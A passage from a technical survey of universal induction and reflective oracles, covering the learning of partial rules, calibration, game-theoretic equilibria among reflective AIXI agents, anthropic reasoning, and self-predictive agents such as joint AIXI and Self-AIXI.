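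Bauwens and Kuznetsov also answered a question from Lattimore and colleagues, who had asked whether the total error on the selected bits is at most proportional to the description length of the rule. They show that for repeated bits the total can be infinite. On some sequences, the total after N steps is at least a constant times log N / log log N for infinitely many N. The sum of the squared errors is always finite, but their bound on it for a rule with a k-bit program is of order $k^4\,4^k$. For classifiers that run within a fixed time limit, they reduce this bound to about $k^3\log^4k$.

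The proof uses a game that shows why M does badly here. Alice places penalties on strings, with a total of at most 1, and Bob divides one unit of probability among strings. Neither can reduce an amount already assigned, just as the estimates of M can only rise. Bob's loss on a path is the sum, over its initial segments, of each segment's penalty divided by the probability he has given it. If Bob knew all the penalties in advance, he could keep his loss on every path to at most 1.

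Alice does better by waiting. She starts with a penalty of 1/4 on 0 and another 1/4 on 00. To keep the cost of 00 at 1 or less, Bob must give 0 a probability of at least 1/2. If he gives it more, he has less than 1/2 left for the string 1, so she puts 1/2 on 1 and the cost there exceeds 1. If he gives it exactly 1/2, all of that probability must go to 00, and she puts 1/2 on 01. Bob has at most 1/2 left for 01, so the cost of that path is at least 1/4 + 1, or 5/4. Alice can make the cost grow without limit by repeating this inside longer and longer strings.

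Bauwens and Kuznetsov apply the result to the question of whether the sun will always rise. As the record of unbroken sunrises grows, M's probability that they will continue forever tends to 1. Now suppose a black box adds an unrelated bit to the record each day. For some outputs of the box, M's probability that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow tends to 0, but these daily probabilities sum to infinity, so the product of the daily probabilities of a sunrise is 0. No program can produce such an output, and every computable probability measure gives the set of such outputs probability zero, so the example shows a limit on the guarantee rather than a likely event.

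### Mathematical questions in the stream

Mathematical patterns often have the same form as the rule for even bits. Lattimore and colleagues describe a sequence that alternates between the text of a program and the first bit that the program outputs. The choice of programs may follow no computable pattern, but each output bit is a computable function of the program before it. Replacing the programs with questions about whether particular digits of pi are 7s gives a stream of unpredictable questions with determined answers. A predictor should be able to learn to answer them without learning to predict which question comes next.

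The rule in this example is undefined for some questions, because some programs never output anything. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the rescaled predictor still learns the answers, as long as the rule works on the questions that actually come up. They leave open the case of a rule that abstains by running forever. For example, suppose bit n records whether program n halts, and the rule runs the program and predicts 1 if the program halts. The rule is right whenever it makes a prediction, but no general procedure can identify the steps at which it makes no prediction.

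All these results assume logical omniscience, unlike the generalised Benford test, which concerns forecasters that must answer before they can finish the calculation.

### A rival that copies the predictor

The reflective predictor ξ learns partial rules by a much shorter argument, which Damini Kusum gives in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*. It compares ξ with a rival hypothesis ν that works as follows:

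1. At each step, run the rule on the history so far.
2. If the rule predicts a bit, output that bit.
3. If the rule makes no prediction, use the oracle to find ξ's forecast and output a 1 with that probability.

Any machine with the oracle can do this, so ν belongs to the reflective class and ξ dominates it. The description of ν consists of the rule, of length K, and a fixed set of instructions for copying ξ. If C covers the cost of these instructions and other constants, then for every string x,

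$$\xi(x)\;\ge\;2^{-(K+C)}\,\nu(x)$$

Now write both sides as products of the probabilities of single bits. On a sequence that follows the repetition rule, ν and ξ give each odd bit the same probability, so these factors cancel. At each even step, ν gives the correct bit probability 1. This leaves

$$\prod_{\text{even }t\,\le\,n}\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;\ge\;2^{-(K+C)}$$

for every n. If K + C is 100 bits, ξ can give the correct even bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times. The error 1 − p is never more than −ln p, so the errors on all the even bits add up to at most 100 ln 2, or about 69.3. This is the kind of bound that Lattimore and colleagues asked about and that fails for the rescaled M. It requires no assumption about the odd bits. An adversary who knows every forecast may choose them.

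The argument fails for M at step 3 because no hypothesis in M's class can calculate M's forecasts. The class contains hypotheses that combine the rule with some other way of predicting the odd bits. But M may predict the odd bits much better than such a hypothesis, and dominance limits only the difference in their total scores. M's large advantage on the odd bits could therefore offset a large loss on the even bits.

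One can also avoid the problem without a reflective oracle by treating the odd bits as inputs that the predictor receives but never has to predict. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that a version of M for this setting has a total error of at most K ln 2 plus a constant. But this approach requires deciding in advance which bits are inputs. The reflective predictor works for every computable division of the bits at once, including rules that overlap or use the history to decide when to predict.

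Kusum states the result for rules that always halt, but the argument extends to the stream of programs and their outputs. If the rule hangs on a question that never comes up, completion fills in ν's forecast there, and ν's probabilities along the actual sequence stay the same. The argument does not extend to a rule that abstains by running forever, because ν never reaches step 3 when the rule abstains, and the oracle may complete ν's forecast with the wrong bit.

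### Taking turns

A partial rule is a sleeping expert that sleeps whenever it makes no prediction. Chiang and Wyeth consider several experts that take turns, with expert $\nu_1$ predicting the first segment of the sequence, $\nu_2$ the next, and so on. A machine that knows the switching times can run each expert in its segment, so dominance gives

$$-\log_2\xi(x)\;\le\;\sum_i L_i\;+\;r\;+\;\sum_iK(\nu_i)$$

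up to a constant. Here $L_i$ is the log loss of expert i on its own segment, in bits, and r is the description length of the switching times. For example, if three experts take 40 bits each to describe and the switching times take 30, the predictor loses at most 150 bits more than the experts do together, apart from the constant. This holds for every string, with no assumption about where it comes from.

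Chiang and Wyeth prove a weaker bound for M, in which the sequence consists of independent segments, whereas each expert in the reflective class can use the whole earlier sequence to predict its own segment. They attribute the difference to how the classes are built, since the reflective class starts from conditional probabilities for the next bit and M's class starts from probabilities for whole strings. They do not prove that M lacks the stronger property. The sequence on which M's predictions of the even bits stay uncertain suggests that M lacks it, at least when the experts switch infinitely often.

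According to a note added in February 2026, researchers at MIRI apparently already knew of the connection. *History of the Development of Logical Induction* dates the discovery to November 2015, when Garrabrant noticed that hypotheses in reflective Solomonoff induction can use the overall distribution. A hypothesis that uses the overall distribution's prediction on a given day keeps its weight, as a sleeping expert should.

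### Incomplete models

A partial rule may also restrict probabilities without fixing them. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) defines an incomplete model as a convex set of probability measures on infinite sequences. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The repetition rule corresponds to the set of all measures under which each even-numbered bit is certain to repeat the one before. An incomplete model combines ordinary probability with Knightian uncertainty, which cannot be expressed as a probability.

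Another of Kosoy's examples has three possible observations and requires each to have a probability of at least 0.1 at every step. This describes any process seen through a sensor that, with probability 0.3, gives a uniformly random reading. Unlike a sleeping expert, this model restricts every forecast but never determines one completely.

Kosoy constructs a forecaster for any countable family of such models, using a market like the one in logical induction. Each model has gamblers who bet when the forecast violates it. Suppose the forecast gives the third observation a probability of 0.02. A gambler can buy a $1 share in it for $0.02, with an expected profit of at least $0.08 under every measure that fits the sensor model. The Hahn–Banach theorem, which is about separating a point from a convex set, guarantees a profitable bet for more complicated models too. A fixed-point theorem then supplies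 forecasts at which the gamblers together make no net profit, so each gambler's profit is bounded and the violations must die out.

If the true measure belongs to one of the models, the forecasts converge to that model with probability 1. If it belongs to several models, the forecasts converge to each of them. This convergence is weaker than in the theorem on merging of opinions, which covers the entire remaining future at once. For the repetition rule, Kosoy's theorem implies that the probability of a match in any pair a fixed distance ahead tends to 1. Whoever constructs the forecaster chooses how far ahead its forecasts must be reliable.

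### The interval theorem

For single bits, a closed convex set of probabilities is just an interval. Kusum therefore considers models with two computable functions, l and u, that give lower and upper bounds on the probability that the next bit is a 1 after each history. Where the model makes no prediction, the bounds are 0 and 1. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the predictor's forecast at step t to the interval, or zero if the forecast is inside it. If the true measure μ respects the bounds after every history, then

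$$2\,\mathbf{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}d_t^{\,2}\Big]\;\le\;(K+C)\ln 2$$

where K is the description length of the two bounds together and C is a constant that does not depend on them.

The proof uses a rival that copies the predictor's forecast when it is inside the interval and otherwise moves it to the nearer end. Suppose the model says that the next bit is a 1 with a probability between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictor's forecast is 0.6. The rival's forecast is then 0.8. If the true probability is 0.9, the rival's expected advantage in log score at this step is

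$$0.9\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4}\approx 0.190$$

The advantage is smallest when the true probability is 0.8, the end of the interval nearest to the forecast. It then equals the relative entropy between the two forecasts, about 0.092. Relative entropy is at least twice the squared difference between the forecasts, which here is 2 × 0.2², or 0.08. So the rival's expected gain is at least $2d_t^2$ at every step, wherever in the interval the true probability lies. Dominance limits the rival's total gain to (K + C) ln 2, and the theorem follows.

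If K + C is 100 bits, the expected number of violations larger than 0.1 is at most about 3,470. The calculation is the same as for Solomonoff's bound on a complete environment of 100 bits, but here the 100 bits describe only the restrictions, and the rest of the environment may be too complex for any program to describe.

When the two bounds coincide wherever the rule makes a prediction, the rule gives exact probabilities for some of the bits. For example, each even bit might repeat the previous bit with probability 0.9. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the rescaled M learns such rules. The interval theorem shows that the reflective predictor does, but it does not settle the question for M.

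Kusum also extends the theorem to events that depend on the next m bits, such as whether the next eight bits contain an even number of 1s. The proof uses m rivals, each of which divides the sequence into blocks of m bits from a different starting point. This replaces the right-hand side with

$$m\,\big(K+\lceil\log_2m\rceil+C\big)\ln 2$$

With K + C still at 100 and m = 8, the expected number of violations larger than 0.1 is at most about 28,600.

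Kosoy's theorem covers more kinds of observation and model than the interval theorem, but it constructs a new forecaster for each family of models and gives no rate of convergence. The interval theorem bounds the errors of a predictor already defined for other purposes, so it seems more useful for judging the reflective predictor, although the size of C is unknown.

### Calibration on every sequence

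The same method proves that the reflective predictor is calibrated. Let $p_t$ be its forecast that bit $x_t$ is a 1. Choose a computable function w that gives each forecast a weight between 0 and 1. As with logical inductors, the weights can pick out the forecasts near 0.8, for example. Kusum proves that if the weights $w(p_t)$ add up to infinity, then

$$\frac{\sum_{t\le n}w(p_t)\,(x_t-p_t)}{\sum_{t\le n}w(p_t)}\;\longrightarrow\;0$$

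This holds on every infinite sequence. Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that a Bayesian's forecasts are calibrated with probability 1 according to the Bayesian's own beliefs, but this doesn't guarantee calibration if those beliefs are wrong.

This time, the rival bets that the forecasts are too low. Choose a fraction y between 0 and 1/2, and let

$$\nu_y(1\mid x_{<t})=p_t\big(1+y\,w(p_t)(1-p_t)\big),\qquad \nu_y(0\mid x_{<t})=(1-p_t)\big(1-y\,w(p_t)\,p_t\big)$$

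The two probabilities add up to 1, and a machine with the oracle can compute them, so ν belongs to the reflective class. If the predictor's forecast is 0.8, the weight is 1 and y is 1/2, the rival's forecast is 0.88. If 90 per cent of the bits with a forecast of 0.8 turn out to be 1s, the rival gains an average of 0.9 ln 1.1 + 0.1 ln 0.6, or about 0.035, per forecast. If the rival's description and the constants take 100 bits in total, its total gain cannot exceed 69.3, so an error of this size can persist for only about 2,000 such forecasts.

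For smaller errors, the rival must make smaller bets. Let $S_n$ be the numerator of the fraction above, $W_n$ the denominator, and $A_y$ the limit on the rival's total gain. For v between −1/2 and 1/2, ln(1 + v) is at least v − v². Applying this to each step and adding up gives $yS_n-y^2W_n\le A_y$, or

$$\frac{S_n}{W_n}\;\le\;\frac{A_y}{y\,W_n}+y$$

As $W_n$ grows, the first term on the right goes to 0, so the average error is eventually at most about $y$. Comparing with a rival that bets in the other direction shows that it is eventually at least about $-y$. Since $y$ can be any small fraction, the average error converges to 0.

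The theorem also covers sequences that the predictor cannot learn, such as the one in which each bit is whichever value the predictor considers less likely, or a 1 if there is a tie. On this sequence, a 0 follows every forecast that gives a 1 a probability above 0.51. If there were infinitely many such forecasts, a weight that selects them would have an average error of more than 1/2, which the theorem rules out. The same argument applies to forecasts below 0.49, and to any other fixed distance from 1/2. The forecasts therefore converge to 1/2, and so does the frequency of 1s.

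This sequence also shows why w must be computable, and therefore continuous. A sharp cutoff could select only the forecasts above 1/2, which are all followed by 0s, or only the others, which are all followed by 1s. At least one of these groups is infinite, and its average error does not converge to 0. Logical inductors have the same limitation because their weightings must also vary continuously with prices.

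| | Logical inductor | Reflective predictor |
|---|---|---|
| When it learns an answer | possibly long after the forecast | before the next forecast |
| What the weights may depend on | market prices so far, through an efficient program | the current forecast, through any program |
| Average weighted error | returns close to 0 again and again, and converges to 0 if earlier answers are available in time | converges to 0 on every sequence |
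| Computability of the forecasts | computable | limit computable, with a suitable oracle |

The reflective predictor has a stronger guarantee mainly because of when it receives the answers. In the example with runs of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sentences about the same late digit of pi, a logical inductor may have to assign probabilities to a whole run before it receives the first answer. A reflective predictor that receives the run as a stream of bits gets the first answer before it forecasts the second, and can learn that the rest of the run repeats it.

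One could try to give logical inductors the same advantage by testing their conditional prices, meaning the price of each sentence given the answers to the earlier ones. *Logical Induction* argues that this would not help much, because a decision usually depends on the unconditional probability of a sentence. Calculating that probability for sentence n would require combining its conditional prices for all $2^{n-1}$ possible sets of earlier answers, and the small errors in those prices could make the result useless.

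## Reflective AIXI among agents as powerful as itself

Hutter turned Solomonoff's predictor into AIXI by adding a rule for choosing actions. Adding such a rule to the reflective predictor gives reflective AIXI, an agent whose possible environments can contain other agents of its own kind. Each agent's best action then depends on what it expects the others to do, and their actions depend on what they expect it to do.

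### Why AIXI cannot model another AIXI

AIXI's hypotheses are ordinary programs, and no ordinary program computes AIXI's actions, so if two AIXIs play a game, neither has the true environment among its hypotheses. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015) gives this as an example of what the reflective version should fix. AIXI would still predict its opponent about as well as any computable predictor could, but Demski and Garrabrant note that the known guarantees for its actions require the true environment to be among its hypotheses.

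Players that are ordinary programs run into a different problem. Suppose two such programs play matching pennies, and each has the other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, every run starts another run, and neither program ever makes a move. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who points out that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game. Classical game theory avoids the problem by treating players as special objects that are separate from the rest of the world and may randomise, whereas reflective AIXI treats other players as ordinary parts of the environment.

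### Constructing the agent

The construction has four parts:

1. An environment is a machine with access to the oracle. It reads the history of actions and percepts (observations with rewards), including the agent's latest action, and outputs the next percept bit by bit. Completion ensures that it always outputs something. The machine may contain other agents as subroutines.
2. The agent's beliefs are a universal mixture ξ of all these environments. The construction used for the reflective predictor makes ξ a member of its own class.
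3. For a history h and an action a, let V(ha) be the highest expected future reward, according to ξ, if the agent takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. Later rewards count for less, and V is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
4. To choose between actions α and β, the agent uses a machine T that outputs a 1 with probability

$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid h)=\tfrac12\big(V(h\alpha)-V(h\beta)+1\big)$$

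The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. It takes action α if the answer is 1 and β if it is 0.

A machine with the oracle can calculate V to any accuracy, because rewards in the distant future contribute little to the total. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, rewards more than 44 steps ahead contribute less than 1 per cent. The machine T can then output a 1 with exactly the required probability by comparing its estimates with a random number, digit by digit.

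If V is 0.7 for α and 0.6 for β, T outputs 1 with probability 0.55, so the oracle must answer 1 and the agent takes the better action. If the two values are equal, T outputs 1 with probability 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, which is fine because both actions are optimal. With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then compares the winner with the third, and so on.

The final oracle call is needed to handle ties, which Leike and Hutter give as one reason AIXI is not limit computable. Because a call to the oracle always returns an answer, the optimal policy is a machine with access to the oracle and can appear inside other agents' environments. Leike and colleagues proved this result, which Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor had stated without proof in 2015. With a limit-computable oracle, the policy is limit computable too. Every environment also has a deterministic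 optimal policy, but typically no machine with the oracle can compute it.

### Matching pennies between two reflective agents

Suppose player 1 wins a point when the coins match, player 2 wins one when they differ, and each player knows the other's code. Let p be the probability that player 1 plays heads, and q the probability that player 2 does.

Player 1 expects q points from heads and 1 − q from tails. Its comparison machine therefore outputs a 1 with probability ½(q − (1 − q) + 1), which is q. Player 2 expects 1 − p points from heads and p from tails, so its machine outputs a 1 with probability 1 − p. The oracle's answers must meet the reflective condition for both machines:

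- If q is above 1/2, player 1 must play heads, so p is 1. Player 2 must then play tails, so q is 0, a contradiction.
- If q is below 1/2, player 1 must play tails, so p is 0. Player 2 must then play heads, so q is 1, also a contradiction.
- If q is exactly 1/2, player 2 is randomising. The oracle permits this only if 1 − p is 1/2, so p is 1/2 as well.

Together, the players act like the liar machine, because player 1 tries to copy player 2 and player 2 tries to do the opposite of player 1.

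The answer comes from the payoffs, not from the threshold of 1/2 in the query. Suppose player 1 gets three points for matching on heads and one for matching on tails. After scaling these to 1 and 1/3, player 1's machine outputs a 1 with probability (2q + 1)/3. This is 1/2 when q is 1/4, so player 2 now plays heads a quarter of the time.

Each pair of probabilities is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in every one-shot game with finitely many players and moves, the players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle meets the reflective condition on the queries they make.

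Leike and colleagues extend the result to games that last forever. If each player knows the game and the others' strategies, optimal strategies exist for all of them at once, and machines with the oracle can compute them. These strategies are best responses even after histories that never occur, which game theorists call subgame perfection.

### The grain-of-truth problem

Players usually have to learn each other's strategies. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This condition is called a grain of truth. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Demski and Garrabrant contrast games, where assuming that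 the truth is among the hypotheses can lead to a contradiction, with ordinary learning, where the assumption may be unrealistic but is usually consistent.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma provides a small class of strategies that contains its own best responses. In any single round, defecting earns more than cooperating, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Strategy $g_t$ cooperates until step $t$ or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. If a player believes that its opponent uses one of these strategies, its best response is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever, which is also one of the strategies $g_t$. This no longer holds if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Making peace with a tit-for-tat player after a defection can earn more than continuing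 to defect, but no $g_t$ does this, so the best response may be outside the class.

The class of all computable strategies does not work either, because the best response to a mixture of all of them need not be computable. Two impossibility results suggested that no large class would work. In 1997 and 2005, John Nachbar showed that in games like matching pennies no class can meet all of these conditions:

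- Learnability: the players learn to predict each other.
- Caution and symmetry: simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions, do not lead out of the class.
- Purity: for every randomised strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one in the class whose every move has more than some fixed probability ε under the randomised strategy.
- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

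Deterministic players already show the conflict, since they cannot both predict each other in matching pennies.

In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered what happens if small random real numbers change the payoffs. A rational player randomises only when two actions have exactly equal value, and these changes almost never leave the values equal. The players therefore act deterministically, and at least one of them must fail to predict the other or fail to act on its prediction.

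### How the reflective class solves it

In the construction above, the mixture ξ is in the reflective class, and a machine with the oracle can compute the best response to it. Leike and colleagues concluded that an environment containing reflective AIXIs is also in the class, so every reflective AIXI gives it positive weight.

Wyeth and colleagues explain how this class avoids both impossibility results. The class meets all of Nachbar's conditions except purity. It fails purity because it contains a strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle for the move of the t-th machine in a list of all machines, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears in that list. If one is number 500, the contrary strategy gives its move a probability of zero at step 500. So no deterministic strategy in the class can replace the contrary strategy in the way that purity requires.

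Foster and Young's result does not apply because the class is countable and so does not include payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers. The values that the players compare also depend on the oracle's answers, so the values can be exactly equal. Similarly, the reflective predictor's forecast is exactly 1/2 when its environment is designed to contradict it.

Leike and colleagues concluded that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to reflective agents, but they did not prove this or construct the class of strategies that the theorem needs. Wyeth and colleagues do both. They apply the self-referential construction of the reflective predictor to actions, which gives a strategy ζ that belongs to the class and dominates every strategy in it. Each player uses ζ as its belief about each opponent. The player's best response to that belief is also a machine with the oracle, so the other players' copies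 of ζ dominate it too.

The later paper also drops Leike and colleagues' requirement that every player know the others are Bayesian, which turns out to be unnecessary. The new proofs also cover players with more than two actions and players whose available actions differ.

### Bayesian players in a known repeated game

In Kalai and Lehrer's setting, the same game repeats forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, but not necessarily the others', and sees the others' moves after every round. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if reflective players hold the belief ζ about one another, then for any ε > 0, with probability 1, play eventually stays close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy.

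In matching pennies, this means that players who care mostly about the current round end up choosing each side about half the time, even though a Bayesian never needs to randomise. If player 1 believes that player 2 will play heads with probability 0.51, its best response is to play heads every time. But player 2's mixture contains that response, so player 2 would learn to exploit it. The randomness comes from the oracle when the two actions have exactly equal value.

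The theorem is about observed play. Suppose two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma always cooperate because each fears that a single defection would end cooperation forever. Each may be wrong, but since neither defects, neither finds out. Their play still matches an equilibrium in which defection really would end cooperation forever. Leike and colleagues had stated the stronger conclusion that each player's policy itself eventually becomes nearly a best response.

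*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) applies Kalai and Lehrer's approach to agents built on language models. It proves that agents reach Nash play along the path they actually follow if they update their beliefs about opponents' strategies, learn to respond optimally in the long run, and meet some further conditions. The proof does not require special training or coordination between the agents.

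### Why Bayesian agents may not explore

If the players must also learn the game, Bayes-optimal play can fail even when their hypotheses include the true game. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically. One example is a dogmatic prior, which assigns high probability to environments where any deviation from some fixed policy leads to zero reward forever.

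Leike and colleagues apply this to matching pennies. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always plays heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins one third. Player 1 could win every round by always playing heads, and player 2 could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads.

With suitable dogmatic priors, however, neither player ever changes its policy. Suppose player 2 plans far ahead and assigns probability 0.7 to disaster after any departure from heads. A departure can then be worth at most 0.3 on average, less than the 1/3 the player already gets. Player 2 therefore never tries tails, so its experience never corrects the belief. Both players predict their own rewards correctly, but they never approach an equilibrium.

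### Thompson sampling in an unknown game

Thompson sampling forces an agent to explore. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Each stretch is long enough that the rewards after it make up only a small fraction of the total, and this fraction shrinks to zero over time.

If player 2 used Thompson sampling with the same beliefs, about three draws in ten would pick an environment without the disaster. In some of these environments, tails would be the optimal action. Player 2 would then play tails, see that no disaster followed, and rule out the environments in which one would have followed.

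In any environment in the reflective class, the expected difference between a Thompson sampling agent's value and the best achievable value tends to zero. Each player's environment includes the other players, so if they all use Thompson sampling, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. This holds for every computable game, including games that never repeat, and the players need not know at first that other players exist. Their strategies are limit computable if the oracle is.

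Wyeth and colleagues require that the weights of the environments add up to 1 and that a machine with the oracle can compute them. The 2016 paper did not state this restriction explicitly. Solomonoff's weights $2^{-K}$ add up to less than 1, so a draw from them would sometimes fail to produce any environment. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but the results might not add up to 1.

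| | Players who know each other's strategies | Bayesian players in a known repeated game | Thompson sampling in an unknown game |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they must learn | nothing | the other players' strategies | the game and the other players |
| Result | exact Nash equilibrium | play becomes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium | each policy is probably nearly a best response |
| After histories that never occur | still best responses | no guarantee | no guarantee |

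The guarantee for Thompson sampling only compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. If the disaster is real, the agent may trigger it while exploring. Every policy is then worth zero, so the agent counts as optimal from that point on. A cautious Bayesian might have avoided the disaster, so the theorem does not show that Thompson sampling is better in a dangerous environment.

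### One oracle for all the players

All these results assume that the players consult the same reflective oracle. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road and get one point each if they choose the same side. If q is the probability that the other driver chooses left, each driver's comparison machine outputs 1 with probability q. In the three consistent solutions, both drivers choose left, both choose right, or each chooses at random and they fail to coordinate half the time. Each reflective oracle selects one of these solutions. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for any Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it.

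The drivers coordinate only because they share an oracle. If one used an oracle that selects left and the other used an oracle that selects right, each would be certain of a false prediction. In a repeated game they might learn from the mismatch, but no theorem guarantees this, because a player that uses a different oracle may be outside the class. Reflective AIXI can still learn to predict opponents that use no oracle, as long as their strategies are computable.

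Wyeth and colleagues accept the objection that a Bayesian whose strategy is private has no convincing reason to play any particular equilibrium. For example, a player whose opponent in rock, paper, scissors has usually played rock might sensibly play paper instead of randomising. Wyeth and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that a shared oracle might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The objection seems serious for strangers in a one-shot game, because the oracle then supplies the agreement that a theory of rational play ought to explain.

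An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player might get 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection, 1 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Defecting then gains a player an extra 1/3 whatever the other player does. The comparison machine therefore outputs the answer for defection with probability 2/3, and every reflective oracle makes both players defect.

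This happens even if the players are exact copies, because each evaluates its action as if the other's choice were fixed. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, agents that also predict their own actions can cooperate with their copies. Reflective AIXI can also cooperate if the game is repeated, because the threat of retaliation can support cooperation. However, the convergence theorems do not imply that the agents will reach the cooperative equilibrium rather than another one.

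### Finding itself among copies

An agent whose world may contain copies of it also faces anthropic questions, questions about what an observer should infer from its own existence and position. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates one man, with a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. The rooms are dark, and each man has to estimate the probability of tails.

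A hypothesis for reflective AIXI must describe a world and the place in it where the agent's percepts come from. If pointing to one of two rooms takes one extra bit, the tails world has weight 1/2 and each room in the heads world has weight 1/4. The probability of tails is therefore 1/2 while the lights are off. When the lights come on and the agent sees a black beard, the probability of tails rises to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4), or 2/3.

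These answers agree with the self-sampling assumption, under which containing more observers does not make a world more probable. However, reflective AIXI gives more weight to places with shorter descriptions, so it does not treat all observers in a world equally. It also considers only places where the percepts so far would exactly match its own.

In another of Bostrom's puzzles, a serpent tells Eve that she is unlikely to have a child, because billions of people would then follow and it would be a remarkable coincidence for her to be among the first two. Reflective AIXI in Eve's position would reject the argument. It already knows that it is Eve, and describing her place in the world takes the same number of bits whether or not billions of people come later.

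The choice of oracle can matter here too. Suppose pressing a button gives 1 point to whoever presses it. If the original agent presses it, that agent also loses 10 points because pressing creates 30 copies, who face the same choice and cannot tell that they are copies. If agents like this press the button, each is the original with probability about 1/31, so pressing gains about 0.7 points on average. If they don't press it, no copies exist, and pressing would lose 9 points. Both policies are self-consistent, and the oracle determines which one the agent follows.

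These calculations assume that the shortest description of an agent's situation consists of a world and a location in it. Nobody has proved this for the reflective class, where the shortest descriptions may depend on the oracle.

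## Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI can model other agents of its own kind, but it does not predict its own behaviour. As in AIXI, each hypothesis in its mixture takes the agent's actions as inputs and gives probabilities only for the percepts that follow. The agent updates its beliefs when percepts arrive and treats its future actions as choices to make.

Demski, Garrabrant and other critics, many of them at MIRI, object that this design leaves the agent outside its world. The world can send AIXI observations and rewards, but none of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world that changes how it selects its actions. Nate Soares gives the example of a box that destroys its prizes if it detects too much heat from an agent's computations. He argues that AIXI could not represent this danger, because it does not model itself as running on hardware.

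An obvious remedy is for the agent to predict its own actions as well. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an early presentation of AIXI, lists "actions as random variables" as a variant still to be explored.

### One sequence for actions and percepts

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyse this variant under the name joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's mixture M to the whole history, with actions and percepts alternating in one sequence. After a history h and an action $a_t$, the probability of a percept $e_t$ is

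$$\frac{M(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{M(h\,a_t)}$$

Joint AIXI then plans with these probabilities as AIXI does, but it also treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and one assigned the agent's latest action a probability of 0.9 while the other assigned it 0.1. After that action, Joint AIXI gives the first hypothesis nine times the weight of the second, whereas AIXI keeps the weights equal until a percept arrives.

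Wyeth and Hutter found that critics had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach fails. Their own proof uses an environment that returns each action as the next percept. AIXI's mixture contains this environment, so by dominance its probability for the correct percepts stays above a fixed constant, whatever the actions are. For joint AIXI, the history is a sequence in which every even symbol repeats the one before. Lattimore and colleagues showed that M's predictions of such repetitions can stay uncertain, so for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's total probability for the correct percepts falls to 0. For example, if the correct percept gets a probability of at most 0.9 at infinitely many steps, 22 such steps bring the total below 0.1.

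Rescaling M again removes the problem in deterministic environments, but the random case is still open.

The theorem allows an adversary to choose the actions. Joint AIXI may never produce such a sequence, so the theorem does not show that it would behave badly. Wyeth and Hutter assume worst-case actions because joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so no known guarantee covers the actions it takes. With a reflective oracle, the agent's policy can belong to the class, which removes the reason for this assumption.

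### A model of one's own policy

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed an agent that replaces most of AIXI's planning with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has two mixtures. One, ξ, predicts percepts, and the other, ζ, is a mixture of policies that predicts the agent's own actions. After history h, the agent chooses

$$a_t\in\arg\max_a\;Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

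where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected future reward if the agent takes action a now, ζ supplies all its later actions and ξ supplies the percepts. AIXI's rule has a maximum at every future step, but this one has a maximum only at the current step.

Self-AIXI can still improve over many steps. It estimates that its chosen action is at least as good as the average action ζ would take. That action then becomes part of the history, and ζ learns to predict such improvements. Choosing a good action is better still when an already improved policy chooses the actions after it, so the effective depth of planning grows. This resembles MuZero, a family of learning programs that train a policy to predict the results of their own search. In small experiments, Catt and colleagues compared computable approximations of the two agents. The Self-AIXI version did better in three environments and equally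 well in the other two.

Catt and colleagues' proof that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI requires ζ to learn the agent's policy, so the class of policies that ζ mixes must contain that policy. They did not construct such a class. Adding the policy to an existing class does not work, because this changes ζ, which changes the values of the actions and may change the policy itself.

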